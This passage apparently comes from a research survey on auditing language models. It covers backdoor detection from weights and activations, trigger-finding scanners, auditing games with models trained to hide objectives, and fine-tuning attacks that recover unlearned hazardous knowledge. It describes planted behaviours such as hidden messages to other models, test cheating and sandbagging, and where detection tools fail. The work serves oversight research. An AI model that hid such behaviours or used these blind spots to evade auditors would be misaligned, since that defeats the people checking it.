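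*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar split in activations. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing features from the running state that passes between layers could suppress the language switch.

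A suspicious token in the weights shows that training treated a phrase as special, but the inspector still has to run the model to check whether the phrase does anything now. That check is quick once there is a candidate, and a confirmed trigger is useful even if nobody understands the mechanism. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from incoming prompts, the average success rate of six backdoors dropped from 100% to 5%. In a separate set of 17 models, an extra round of fine-tuning on clean data, a common precaution, left the success rate at 99%.

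### Using the weight difference to monitor a running model

The main directions of a weight difference can also be used to monitor a model in use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They recorded the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction as it processed ordinary conversations. They then flagged any input that produced a similarity outside the recorded range.

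The false-alarm rate has an upper limit. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low along a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% after roughly 256,000 inputs. Measured rates in the backdoor tests were already below 1%.

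Zhong and Raghunathan report that their monitor caught 93% to 100% of triggered conversations across nine kinds of backdoored model, but their results also include an adapter on which it caught only 67%. They attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations, and the monitor did much better in a rerun with different words. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while BEAT, a black-box detector, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The ordinary conversations in this comparison included attempted jailbreaks, which made the task harder than BEAT's original test, which used 100 short prompts.

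This is good evidence that weights can improve a monitor, but a monitor detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge a similar limit for inspections before release, since their method can't find a backdoor if no trigger appears in the sample conversations. The method did find habits that nobody had planted when they ran a million conversations through three popular models. For instance, several directions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B related to emoji. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Black-box testers could easily have found this if they had thought to count emoji.

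### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

Microsoft's scanner goes further towards finding a trigger that nobody has typed. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in stages:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens produces 510 pieces of text, which often include poisoned examples, trigger and all.
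2. It groups similar texts and extracts the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts fragments of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.

The score combines three signs of a trigger: the output changes, it becomes less varied, and the model's attention to the trigger is largely isolated from the rest of the prompt. Attention here means the numbers that set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The scanner needs the model's files to read these numbers, but it doesn't calculate gradients or retrain the model. It also doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to fragments. In one version of Gemma 3 270M, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

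*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, far larger than those Bulut and Khilar tested. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that fixed responses are the easiest case and recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

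Later tests by other researchers showed that the scanner depends on leaked triggers. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on a public backdoored model, and it ranked the true trigger first. It extracted nothing from two other models with fully effective triggers. It also flagged none of 18 models whose poisoned behaviour appeared on certain tasks instead of after a particular phrase, because it was built to look for a trigger and these models had none. The text it extracted from all 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, which might have made a human reader suspicious.

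Triggers that are ideas instead of fixed phrases cause similar problems. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to a user's obsession with a fictional series. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested only the scanner's premise, but a scanner can't score a trigger that never appears in its candidate list.

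### How many alarms would be real

An inspector who gets an alarm wants to know the chance that the model really has a backdoor. If a share p of all models have one, h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = hp ÷ (hp + f(1 − p))

At the detection and false-alarm rates on Bulut's weight page, 81% of flags are correct if one model in ten has a backdoor, about 28% if one in 100 does, and under 4% if one in 1,000 does. Nobody knows what share of the models people download have backdoors. An inspector with reason to distrust a supplier can take an alarm much more seriously than one screening an entire public library.

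A false-alarm rate estimated from few clean models is imprecise. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but if it wrongly flagged one clean model in five, there would still be about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of that result. The usual 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate after 0 false alarms in 13 is 21%. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct if one model in 100 were backdoored, first at the measured false-alarm rate and then at its upper limit.

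| Method | Hits | False alarms | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | Flags right, measured rate | Flags right, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page, Bulut | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 4.1% | 28% | 17% |
| Token check, Bulut | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 2.9% | 61% | 25% |
| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% | 100% | 4% |

The scanner's perfect record is therefore consistent with it being anything from excellent to nearly useless as a screen for rare backdoors. It is probably much better than the worst case, and it also outputs a candidate trigger that an inspector can test, which would rule out many false alarms. Testing the scanner on a few hundred more clean models would settle the question. Such models are easy to find because public model libraries contain many ordinary fine-tunes, although nobody can be sure that all of those are clean.

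### Searching without a trusted base model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the inspector a suspect model's weights but no trusted base model for comparison. The inspector knew which behaviour to worry about, such as a failure to refuse harmful requests. The researchers built roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

The most successful search didn't use the weights. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into around 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three searches that used gradients never found the trigger. They repeatedly found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which also produce harmful answers and are evidently easier to find by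 following a gradient.

Hughes and colleagues made the token search much easier by putting the planted trigger on the list of candidates. They were testing whether an inspector would recognise the trigger after trying it. Listing every candidate is feasible for a one-token trigger, though testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts already takes 3.6 million model runs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token combinations.

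Recognition was difficult too. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, poisoned to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so its first place meant nothing. In another Qwen3-4B model the trigger ranked 345th. The weights helped at this stage. Hughes and colleagues used gradients to measure how closely the input was tied to the weights that produce a refusal, and took the ratio

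ρ = (strength of that tie with the candidate token) ÷ (strength without it)

Planted triggers tended to give a low ρ, while most jailbreak-like tokens gave a higher one. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the method section sets the cut-off at 0.70, while the results use 0.80, so the filter still needs to be tested with a cut-off fixed in advance.

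Some backdoored models also showed shifts of up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests common misconceptions, while their other scores barely moved. Hughes and colleagues suggest that inspectors could watch for this shift as a sign of a backdoor, but they measured it against matched clean fine-tunes, which their inspector doesn't have.

### Larger models and less convenient triggers

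The longest experience with these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency that began in 2020. Teams competed to detect backdoors in models that the organisers had prepared, starting with image classifiers and ending with language models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces that backdoors left in the weights were too faint to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion, the search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

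They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that no attacker had planted. If most cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that just as well as a planted trigger. An alarm on a supposedly clean model may therefore point to a real weakness, which makes false alarms hard to count.

Studies of adapters agree that model size affects backdoor detection. Khilar cites a study by Lelle in which a detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection thresholds set on models of one size didn't work on models of another.

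Detection does not always get worse as small models get larger. Bulut repeated a reduced version of the experiment on a model with 1 billion weights, and the reviewer flagged 9 of 9 backdoored models and 0 of 27 clean ones. The row that revealed the redirect stood out about twice as much as it had in the 270-million-weight model. The decline may therefore depend on the method and the kind of fine-tuning as well as on size, but 36 models are too few to establish this, and 1 billion weights is still small.

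Bulut describes work by Zeng and co-authors on models of 8 to 31 billion weights, in which two AI auditors could inspect the weights and run the models. Backdoors had been planted in 114 copies by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of these copies and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Among 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. With so few verdicts, it is of limited use to someone deciding whether to install a model, even though it rarely raises false alarms.

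Experiments on small models with known triggers show that ordinary poisoning can leave a readable trace. They also allow controls that would be impossible on a model with unknown flaws, such as deleting the rows that contain the trace or comparing hundreds of clean versions. A method that can't find a redirect in a tiny model's adapter is unlikely to do better on a larger model. Success rates don't carry over in the same way, because they depend on the experimenter's choice of trigger, behaviour and amount of poison. The inspector also benefits from choices that a real attacker would have no reason to make. Bulut's brief stated outright that web addresses should not change, and Khilar's triggers contained distinctive words such as "ledger" and "dossier".

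Qin, Hua and colleagues ran into this problem with triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Starting from the known bad behaviour, they searched the model's internal activity for the condition that triggered it. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and no list of tokens or phrases, including theirs, would contain those.

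## Experiments that look for hidden behaviours and secrets

Many hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase for an inspector to find. A model might favour one country's interests whenever it discusses foreign policy, or answer as though it knew the user's gender while denying that it knows. Researchers study such cases with auditing games. They train a model to have a secret, train it further not to reveal the secret when asked, and then have auditors with different tools, who may be people or AI agents, look for it.

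### The blind audit of 2025

Much of the later work builds on a game that Anthropic published in March 2025 as "Auditing language models for hidden objectives". The model in this game had learned to exploit the biases of reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal that objective. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public copy of this model that other researchers built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Those researchers taught the copy its objective with invented documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it not to disclose what it had learned.

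Four teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its secret objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. People can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but we can't tell from this result how much access to the weights helped. Access to the training data is a serious alternative explanation. If a model learned its objective partly from documents that describe it, an auditor who can search those documents may find the objective without examining the weights. A win by a team with both weights and training data is therefore weak evidence for the value of the weights. The later games give a cleaner comparison because their auditors don't see the training data.

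Games with human players are also hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer can't play again. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced the people with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved Anthropic's game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it got stuck on an early guess. When many agents with the same tools worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%, so more searching alone tripled the success rate.

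### How the tools read and change activations

Most white-box tools in these games read a model's activations or change them.

The logit lens is the simplest. It takes the calculation that turns a model's final activations into token scores and applies it early, to activations h from a middle layer:

score of token k = wₖ · norm(h)

Here wₖ is the list of numbers that the model stores for token k, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. The highest-scoring tokens are roughly those the model would have given the highest probability if it had stopped at that layer. When a model gives hints about a secret word, the word may score highly in the middle layers even though later layers keep it out of the answer.

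A sparse autoencoder rewrites the same activations as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction d and a strength f on the current token. The autoencoder's training keeps nearly all the f's at zero, which makes each active feature more likely to stand for one concept. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

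Even so, a short conversation can activate hundreds of features, and most have nothing to do with a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked them with a formula borrowed from search engines:

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1 ÷ share of ordinary text that activates the feature)

A feature active on 1% of ordinary text gets a multiplier of 4.6, while one active on half of it gets 0.7. Common features such as punctuation therefore rank lower.

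Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. Testers can compute this direction by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Sheshadri and colleagues made a direction from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, hoping it would push a model towards disclosing its behaviour.

An activation oracle is a second language model that accepts activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on simple tasks and found that it could also retrieve secrets from models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide them. Auditors conveniently get a description instead of a list of tokens, but the language model that writes it can fail in its own ways. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles trained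 on models that were hiding a secret word such as "leaf" or "moon". These oracles did not name the word because something in their own output stage suppressed it, although simpler methods could still decode it from the activations of both the oracle and the model under study.

### Three secrets, and the first words of an answer

Cywiński and colleagues tested black-box and white-box tools on three kinds of secret:

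- A "taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word doesn't appear in the model's training data.
- A second model receives an ordinary request together with an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model obeys both but won't reveal what the encoded instruction says.
- A third model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

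The auditor was a smaller language model than the one it audited, to imitate people checking systems more capable than their tools. It was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

On ordinary conversations, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also tested these tools on the original models, before fine-tuning had added any secrets. There the output no longer helped, except with the encoded instructions, where it still helped because Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64. So the tools were detecting something that the fine-tuning had added. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of features, probably because each secret could be summed up in a word or short phrase.

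The ranking changed when the auditor's material came from direct questions about the secret. The best technique was prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A close relative makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. The tester supplies a reply that invites the user to guess the secret, and the model then fills in the guess. Both techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. (A coin toss would get the gender right half the time.)

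White-box tools still helped with these two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues give the plausible reason that a model can refuse a question without using the secret. The secret then never enters the activations, so no tool can read it there.

No technique worked well when testers asked the taboo models directly about their secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Prefilling worked notably better when testers asked for the word in another language or added random noise to the activations. Adding noise requires white-box access, so combining black-box and white-box tools may work best for strongly suppressed secrets.

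Prefilling is a black-box method, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow it. An outside tester would need an interface that accepts a half-written answer or user turn. Developers could offer one without releasing weights, and in these experiments prefilling was more useful than access to the activations.

The auditor saw only a single exchange, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable language model might have uncovered the secrets through a longer conversation. A tool that outperforms black-box testing limited to one exchange may not outperform more extensive questioning.

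### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the chat-only tester a fairer chance in AuditBench. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours show up in many conversations, such as flattering the user or trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others appear only in particular situations. One model invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be producing training data for other models.

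The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional assistant had shown the behaviour. Each model then went through one of two kinds of training not to confess. The milder kind used example conversations in which the model kept the secret, and the stricter kind also penalised its earlier confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training, this produced 56 models.

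The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn or free text completion, with the investigator choosing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
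| Prefilling, with a helper model choosing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Free text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Free text completion removes the chat format and has the model being tested continue raw text. The helper model writes many varied openings, runs the tested model on all of them and returns the results. In a comparison by Shenoy and colleagues that used the same investigator set-up, the best white-box tool reached 44%.

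Text completion with a helper worked much better when the behaviour had been planted through documents than through conversations. On document-trained models, it succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder secrecy training and 82.6% after the stricter kind. The overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models are equal in size, so the rate for conversation-trained models was only about 31%. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when asked for free text.

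The benefit of white-box tools similarly depended on the training. Averaged over all five tools, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points after the stricter training. Activation oracles and steering with a direction taken from prefilled confessions did comparatively well, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little.

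The hardest models were those trained on conversations and then given the stricter secrecy training. The investigator succeeded on them 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Almost nothing helped on these models, so the results don't show that black-box methods can find this sort of secret.

In one case, white-box tools helped the investigator find a behaviour that chat alone usually missed, but better black-box methods also found it. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator knew which subject to ask about. It succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle and 15 times each with prefilling and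 text completion, which are both black-box methods.

None of the white-box tools revealed the favouritism of the model that praises only Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation using the helper model's prompts, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator noticed this, compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it. The white-box tests used activations from 50 general questions, which were unlikely to elicit the favouritism.

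### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Some tools displayed good evidence and still failed to improve the investigator's score. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

This was partly because the investigator, when given free text completion without a helper, never used it in two thirds of its attempts. When it had prefilling, it often started the suspect's answer with words the suspect would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed both problems by automatically generating a wide range of prompts, which accounts for most of the increase from about 35% to between 52% and 58%.

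False leads were another cause. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. The Petri transcripts also misled the investigator. After reading the summaries, it questioned the suspect about a third as often as it did without them, and many of its questions concerned self-preservation, which was irrelevant to the planted behaviours.

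The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its sparse autoencoder features included references to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. It could misread black-box evidence too. One summary described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator took it for flattery.

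AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with a particular investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. White-box tools may benefit more, because a list of features is harder to interpret than a sample of bad behaviour. To make the white-box output readable, the researchers already had to put the sparse autoencoder and activation oracle results through several rounds of filtering, which they tuned on 12 of the 56 models.

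### Asking a model about its own weight difference

Another approach trains a language model to explain the weight difference between the suspect and its base model. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, using a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tuned many copies of a model in known ways, and trained one LoRA adapter to make any of those copies describe its own change. An inspector then attaches the adapter to a suspect with the same base model and asks it what it learned from fine-tuning.

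Shenoy and colleagues found that the original method worked on narrow, familiar kinds of behaviour but did not extend to new ones. They trained a larger version, which they call an introspection adapter, on about 600 models with planted quirks, backdoors, roles and habits. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the change that planted behaviour i, and A the adapter, training minimises

−log P(correct description of behaviour i | question), computed by M + Δᵢ + A

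Training changes only A, and every model uses the same A, so A can't simply memorise one behaviour. A second stage of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

This method still requires running the model being tested and asking it questions, so it doesn't read the weights directly. The adapter seems to make the model report something it already represents. In a test on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, adding a single fixed vector to the activations of one layer made correct reports 2.4 times as common.

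On AuditBench, an investigator with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper. The adapter's lead over text completion is one percentage point, or about half a model out of 56, so the two are effectively tied.

The adapter found things that questioning alone missed. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English, so a black-box tester who didn't know the cipher would have seen a normal model. The adapter's reports pointed to the loss of safety training in seven of the nine at least once over five runs, with an average success rate of 57.8%. The reports never mentioned a cipher.

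The adapter also revealed 16 of the 52 biases in the public copy of Anthropic's 2025 model, compared with 2 when the researchers asked without it. But it never revealed the common cause of those biases, which was the model's objective of scoring well with reward models. This was the objective that the human teams had to find.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway, especially if the inspector attaches it to the base model itself. AuditBench doesn't count false alarms, so they hardly affect the adapter's score. In a real inspection of a mostly harmless model, someone would have to check every false alarm.

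### Reading the adapter without running the suspect

LoRAcles are separate language models that take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about it. Unlike an introspection adapter, a LoRAcle works without running the model being inspected. It uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in the adapter's weights, then feeds them into its own activations as if they were tokens. The version for Qwen3-14B takes up to 32 directions from each of seven places in each of the model's 40 layers, for a total of up to 8,960.

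To train such a reader, the researchers fine-tune thousands of adapters on small sets of web documents and generate questions about the documents. In the training data for *LoRAcles*, one question is whether an adapter has learned about dog adoption, and the correct answer mentions breeds, medical checks and home visits. The training set can grow very large because nobody has to collect bad behaviours by hand.

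A reader trained like this could give plausible answers without using the weights, so its developers need a control. In one test, a *LoRAcle* built on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model answered questions about 181 adapters unseen in training. Its average error on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right adapter's weights, 2.49 with random numbers and 2.68 with another adapter's weights. Each token of the correct answer was therefore about 2.4 times as likely with the right weights as with another adapter's. The reader evidently used information from the weights, and the wrong weights misled it more than random numbers did.

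*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench and the first useful descriptions of backdoor triggers that depend on meaning. By contrast, Bulut's general-purpose reviewer, which worked from a one-page summary of the weights, found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters. A model trained on thousands of adapters may learn patterns that a summary leaves out.

The detailed scores for one version are less impressive than that ranking suggests. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, the developer ceselder tested a reader trained on 25,000 adapters, a quarter of the largest number in *LoRAcles*. At least one of its six answers matched the planted behaviour for 48.2% of the AuditBench models, but only 13.1% of its individual answers were right. The 48.2% is probably somewhat high, because ceselder chose the stage of training at which the reader scored best on AuditBench itself. In another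 test with the same number of directions, the rate was 35.7%. Wording the correct answers as looser descriptions of the planted behaviours would have raised scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

None of these figures is directly comparable with the 58.0% for text completion. The LoRAcle gives six answers with no follow-up, while AuditBench's investigator chats with the model being tested and makes ten guesses. AuditBench's main results also come from a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. This LoRAcle reads adapters for Qwen3-14B, in which some behaviours are weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the Qwen versions and kept the seven that showed their behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original model. A tool may miss the behaviour in the other six because there is little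 to find.

The new methods weaken AuditBench's original ranking, which put black-box tools well ahead of white-box ones. With an introspection adapter, white-box access now performs about as well as the best black-box tool, and LoRAcles may do better. Neither method has yet clearly beaten black-box tools in a comparison that uses equal conditions and counts false alarms. *LoRAcles* warns that the readers report behaviours the model doesn't have and detect only the most prominent changes, so they are of limited use on models with broader training.

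A simpler method that uses the weight difference works much better on some test models than on others. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes replacing each matrix of changes with its strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and then auditing the resulting model. This succeeded on 85% to 98% of document-trained AuditBench models but on only 18% to 38% of conversation-trained ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* attributes the successes to planted behaviour being concentrated in one direction. Another possible reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues trained the secrecy separately and added it afterwards, so the strongest component might keep the behaviour but lose much of the secrecy.

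### Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read

A model fine-tuned on thousands of texts about one subject may carry that subject into everything it does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it does, and that the trace is easy to see. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and its base model, took the activations from a middle layer on the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position j:

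δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model)

δ often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. An ideal trace-free model would give a δ with no recognisable meaning. To translate δ into words, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat the preceding token, and looked at which tokens became more likely. They also used δ to steer the model's output. In a model that had learned to prefer cats only from lists of numbers, the likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered this model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

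Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that was given these tokens and the steered answers identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and specific details over 30 times as well. This is one of the largest advantages for white-box methods in this research, but the team treats it mainly as a warning about the test models.

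The researchers traced the effect to overfitting. All the training examples for such a model share a subject, so the model learns a constant push towards it. Removing the push made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the behaviour they wanted to plant. *Diff Mining* can find the same kind of trace without white-box access. It recovers the subject of fine-tuning by comparing the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, again on unrelated text.

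In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their taboo and gender models only on examples related to the secret, and white-box tools did very well on the taboo models. They later added ten ordinary examples for every one that involved the secret. The white-box tools were then largely ineffective on direct questions to the new taboo models. Most of the tools' apparent success had therefore come from the choice of training data.

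The AuditBench results fit the same explanation. Its invented documents all concern one fictional assistant's behaviour, while half of its training conversations are ordinary. White-box tools helped mainly on the models trained on the documents, but so did text completion, the best black-box tool. The readable trace makes both kinds of method look better than they are, so the objection gives more reason to doubt the high success rates than the ranking of the tools.

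Behaviours that nobody planted probably leave a fainter trace. They may emerge from many stages of training on varied data, and an inspector may have no version of the model from just before they appeared. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this situation by training their adapter on a base model that already had an AuditBench behaviour. The adapter then reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of its answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added afterwards.

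Planted secrets are also harder to uncover by questioning than natural ones, because their makers have trained the models to resist it. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident may display it to anyone who raises the right subject, or admit to it when asked. The test models therefore contain unusually clear traces for white-box tools to find, but are unusually resistant to direct questions. Black-box tools still matched or beat most white-box ones in these games, though by sampling text in unusual ways rather than by asking. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which of their four groups of models most resembles a future model with a concealed aim. If it is the group with conversation training and strict secrecy, none of the 12 tools they added to ordinary chat would have made much difference.

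## Experiments that retrain a model to recover withheld abilities

A language model that fails a virology test may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Developers deliberately train models to withhold knowledge by refusing dangerous requests, and researchers have developed unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge entirely. A model could also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In each case, the tester sees only poor answers or refusals, which don't show whether the ability is absent or suppressed. A suppressed ability is more worrying because someone may find an easy way to restore it.

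### Suppressed and absent abilities

Retraining can reveal a difference between models that give nearly the same outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the difference was close to zero. Even a tester who could see every output probability would have found the two models equally bad at Korean. But when both were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

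Retraining can recover withheld abilities because training tends to change how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by restoring parts of an unlearned model to their original state. Restoring the weights that seem to store facts recovered almost nothing, with a score below 0.001, so unlearning had evidently not damaged them. Restoring the signals that control when the model draws on those facts raised the score above 0.9.

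Fine-tuning can quickly reverse unlearning, even when prompts recover none of the targeted knowledge. In one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a model's score on the targeted material from 78.90 to 0. Special prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the conversation and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to recover the knowledge, but retraining brought the score back to 78.21.

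### Sixty-five models that unlearned biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared changing the prompt with changing the model much more broadly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. One more model, released by another group, brought the total to 65. To measure how much of this knowledge remained, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 0.25 on average.

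They then attacked the models in 11 ways. Five input attacks changed only the prompt. Six tampering attacks changed the model itself: two disturbed its internal values as it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

The unlearning method that best suppressed biology while preserving other abilities was representation rerouting, which trains the model to process harmful text in a scrambled way. The original model scored 0.70 and the rerouted one 0.26. The best input attack raised this to 0.28, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. As shares of the original model's above-chance score, those results are

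input attack: (0.28 − 0.25) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 7%

tampering attack: (0.66 − 0.25) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 91%

A tester who had only the five input attacks would have concluded that the model knew almost no hazardous biology.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
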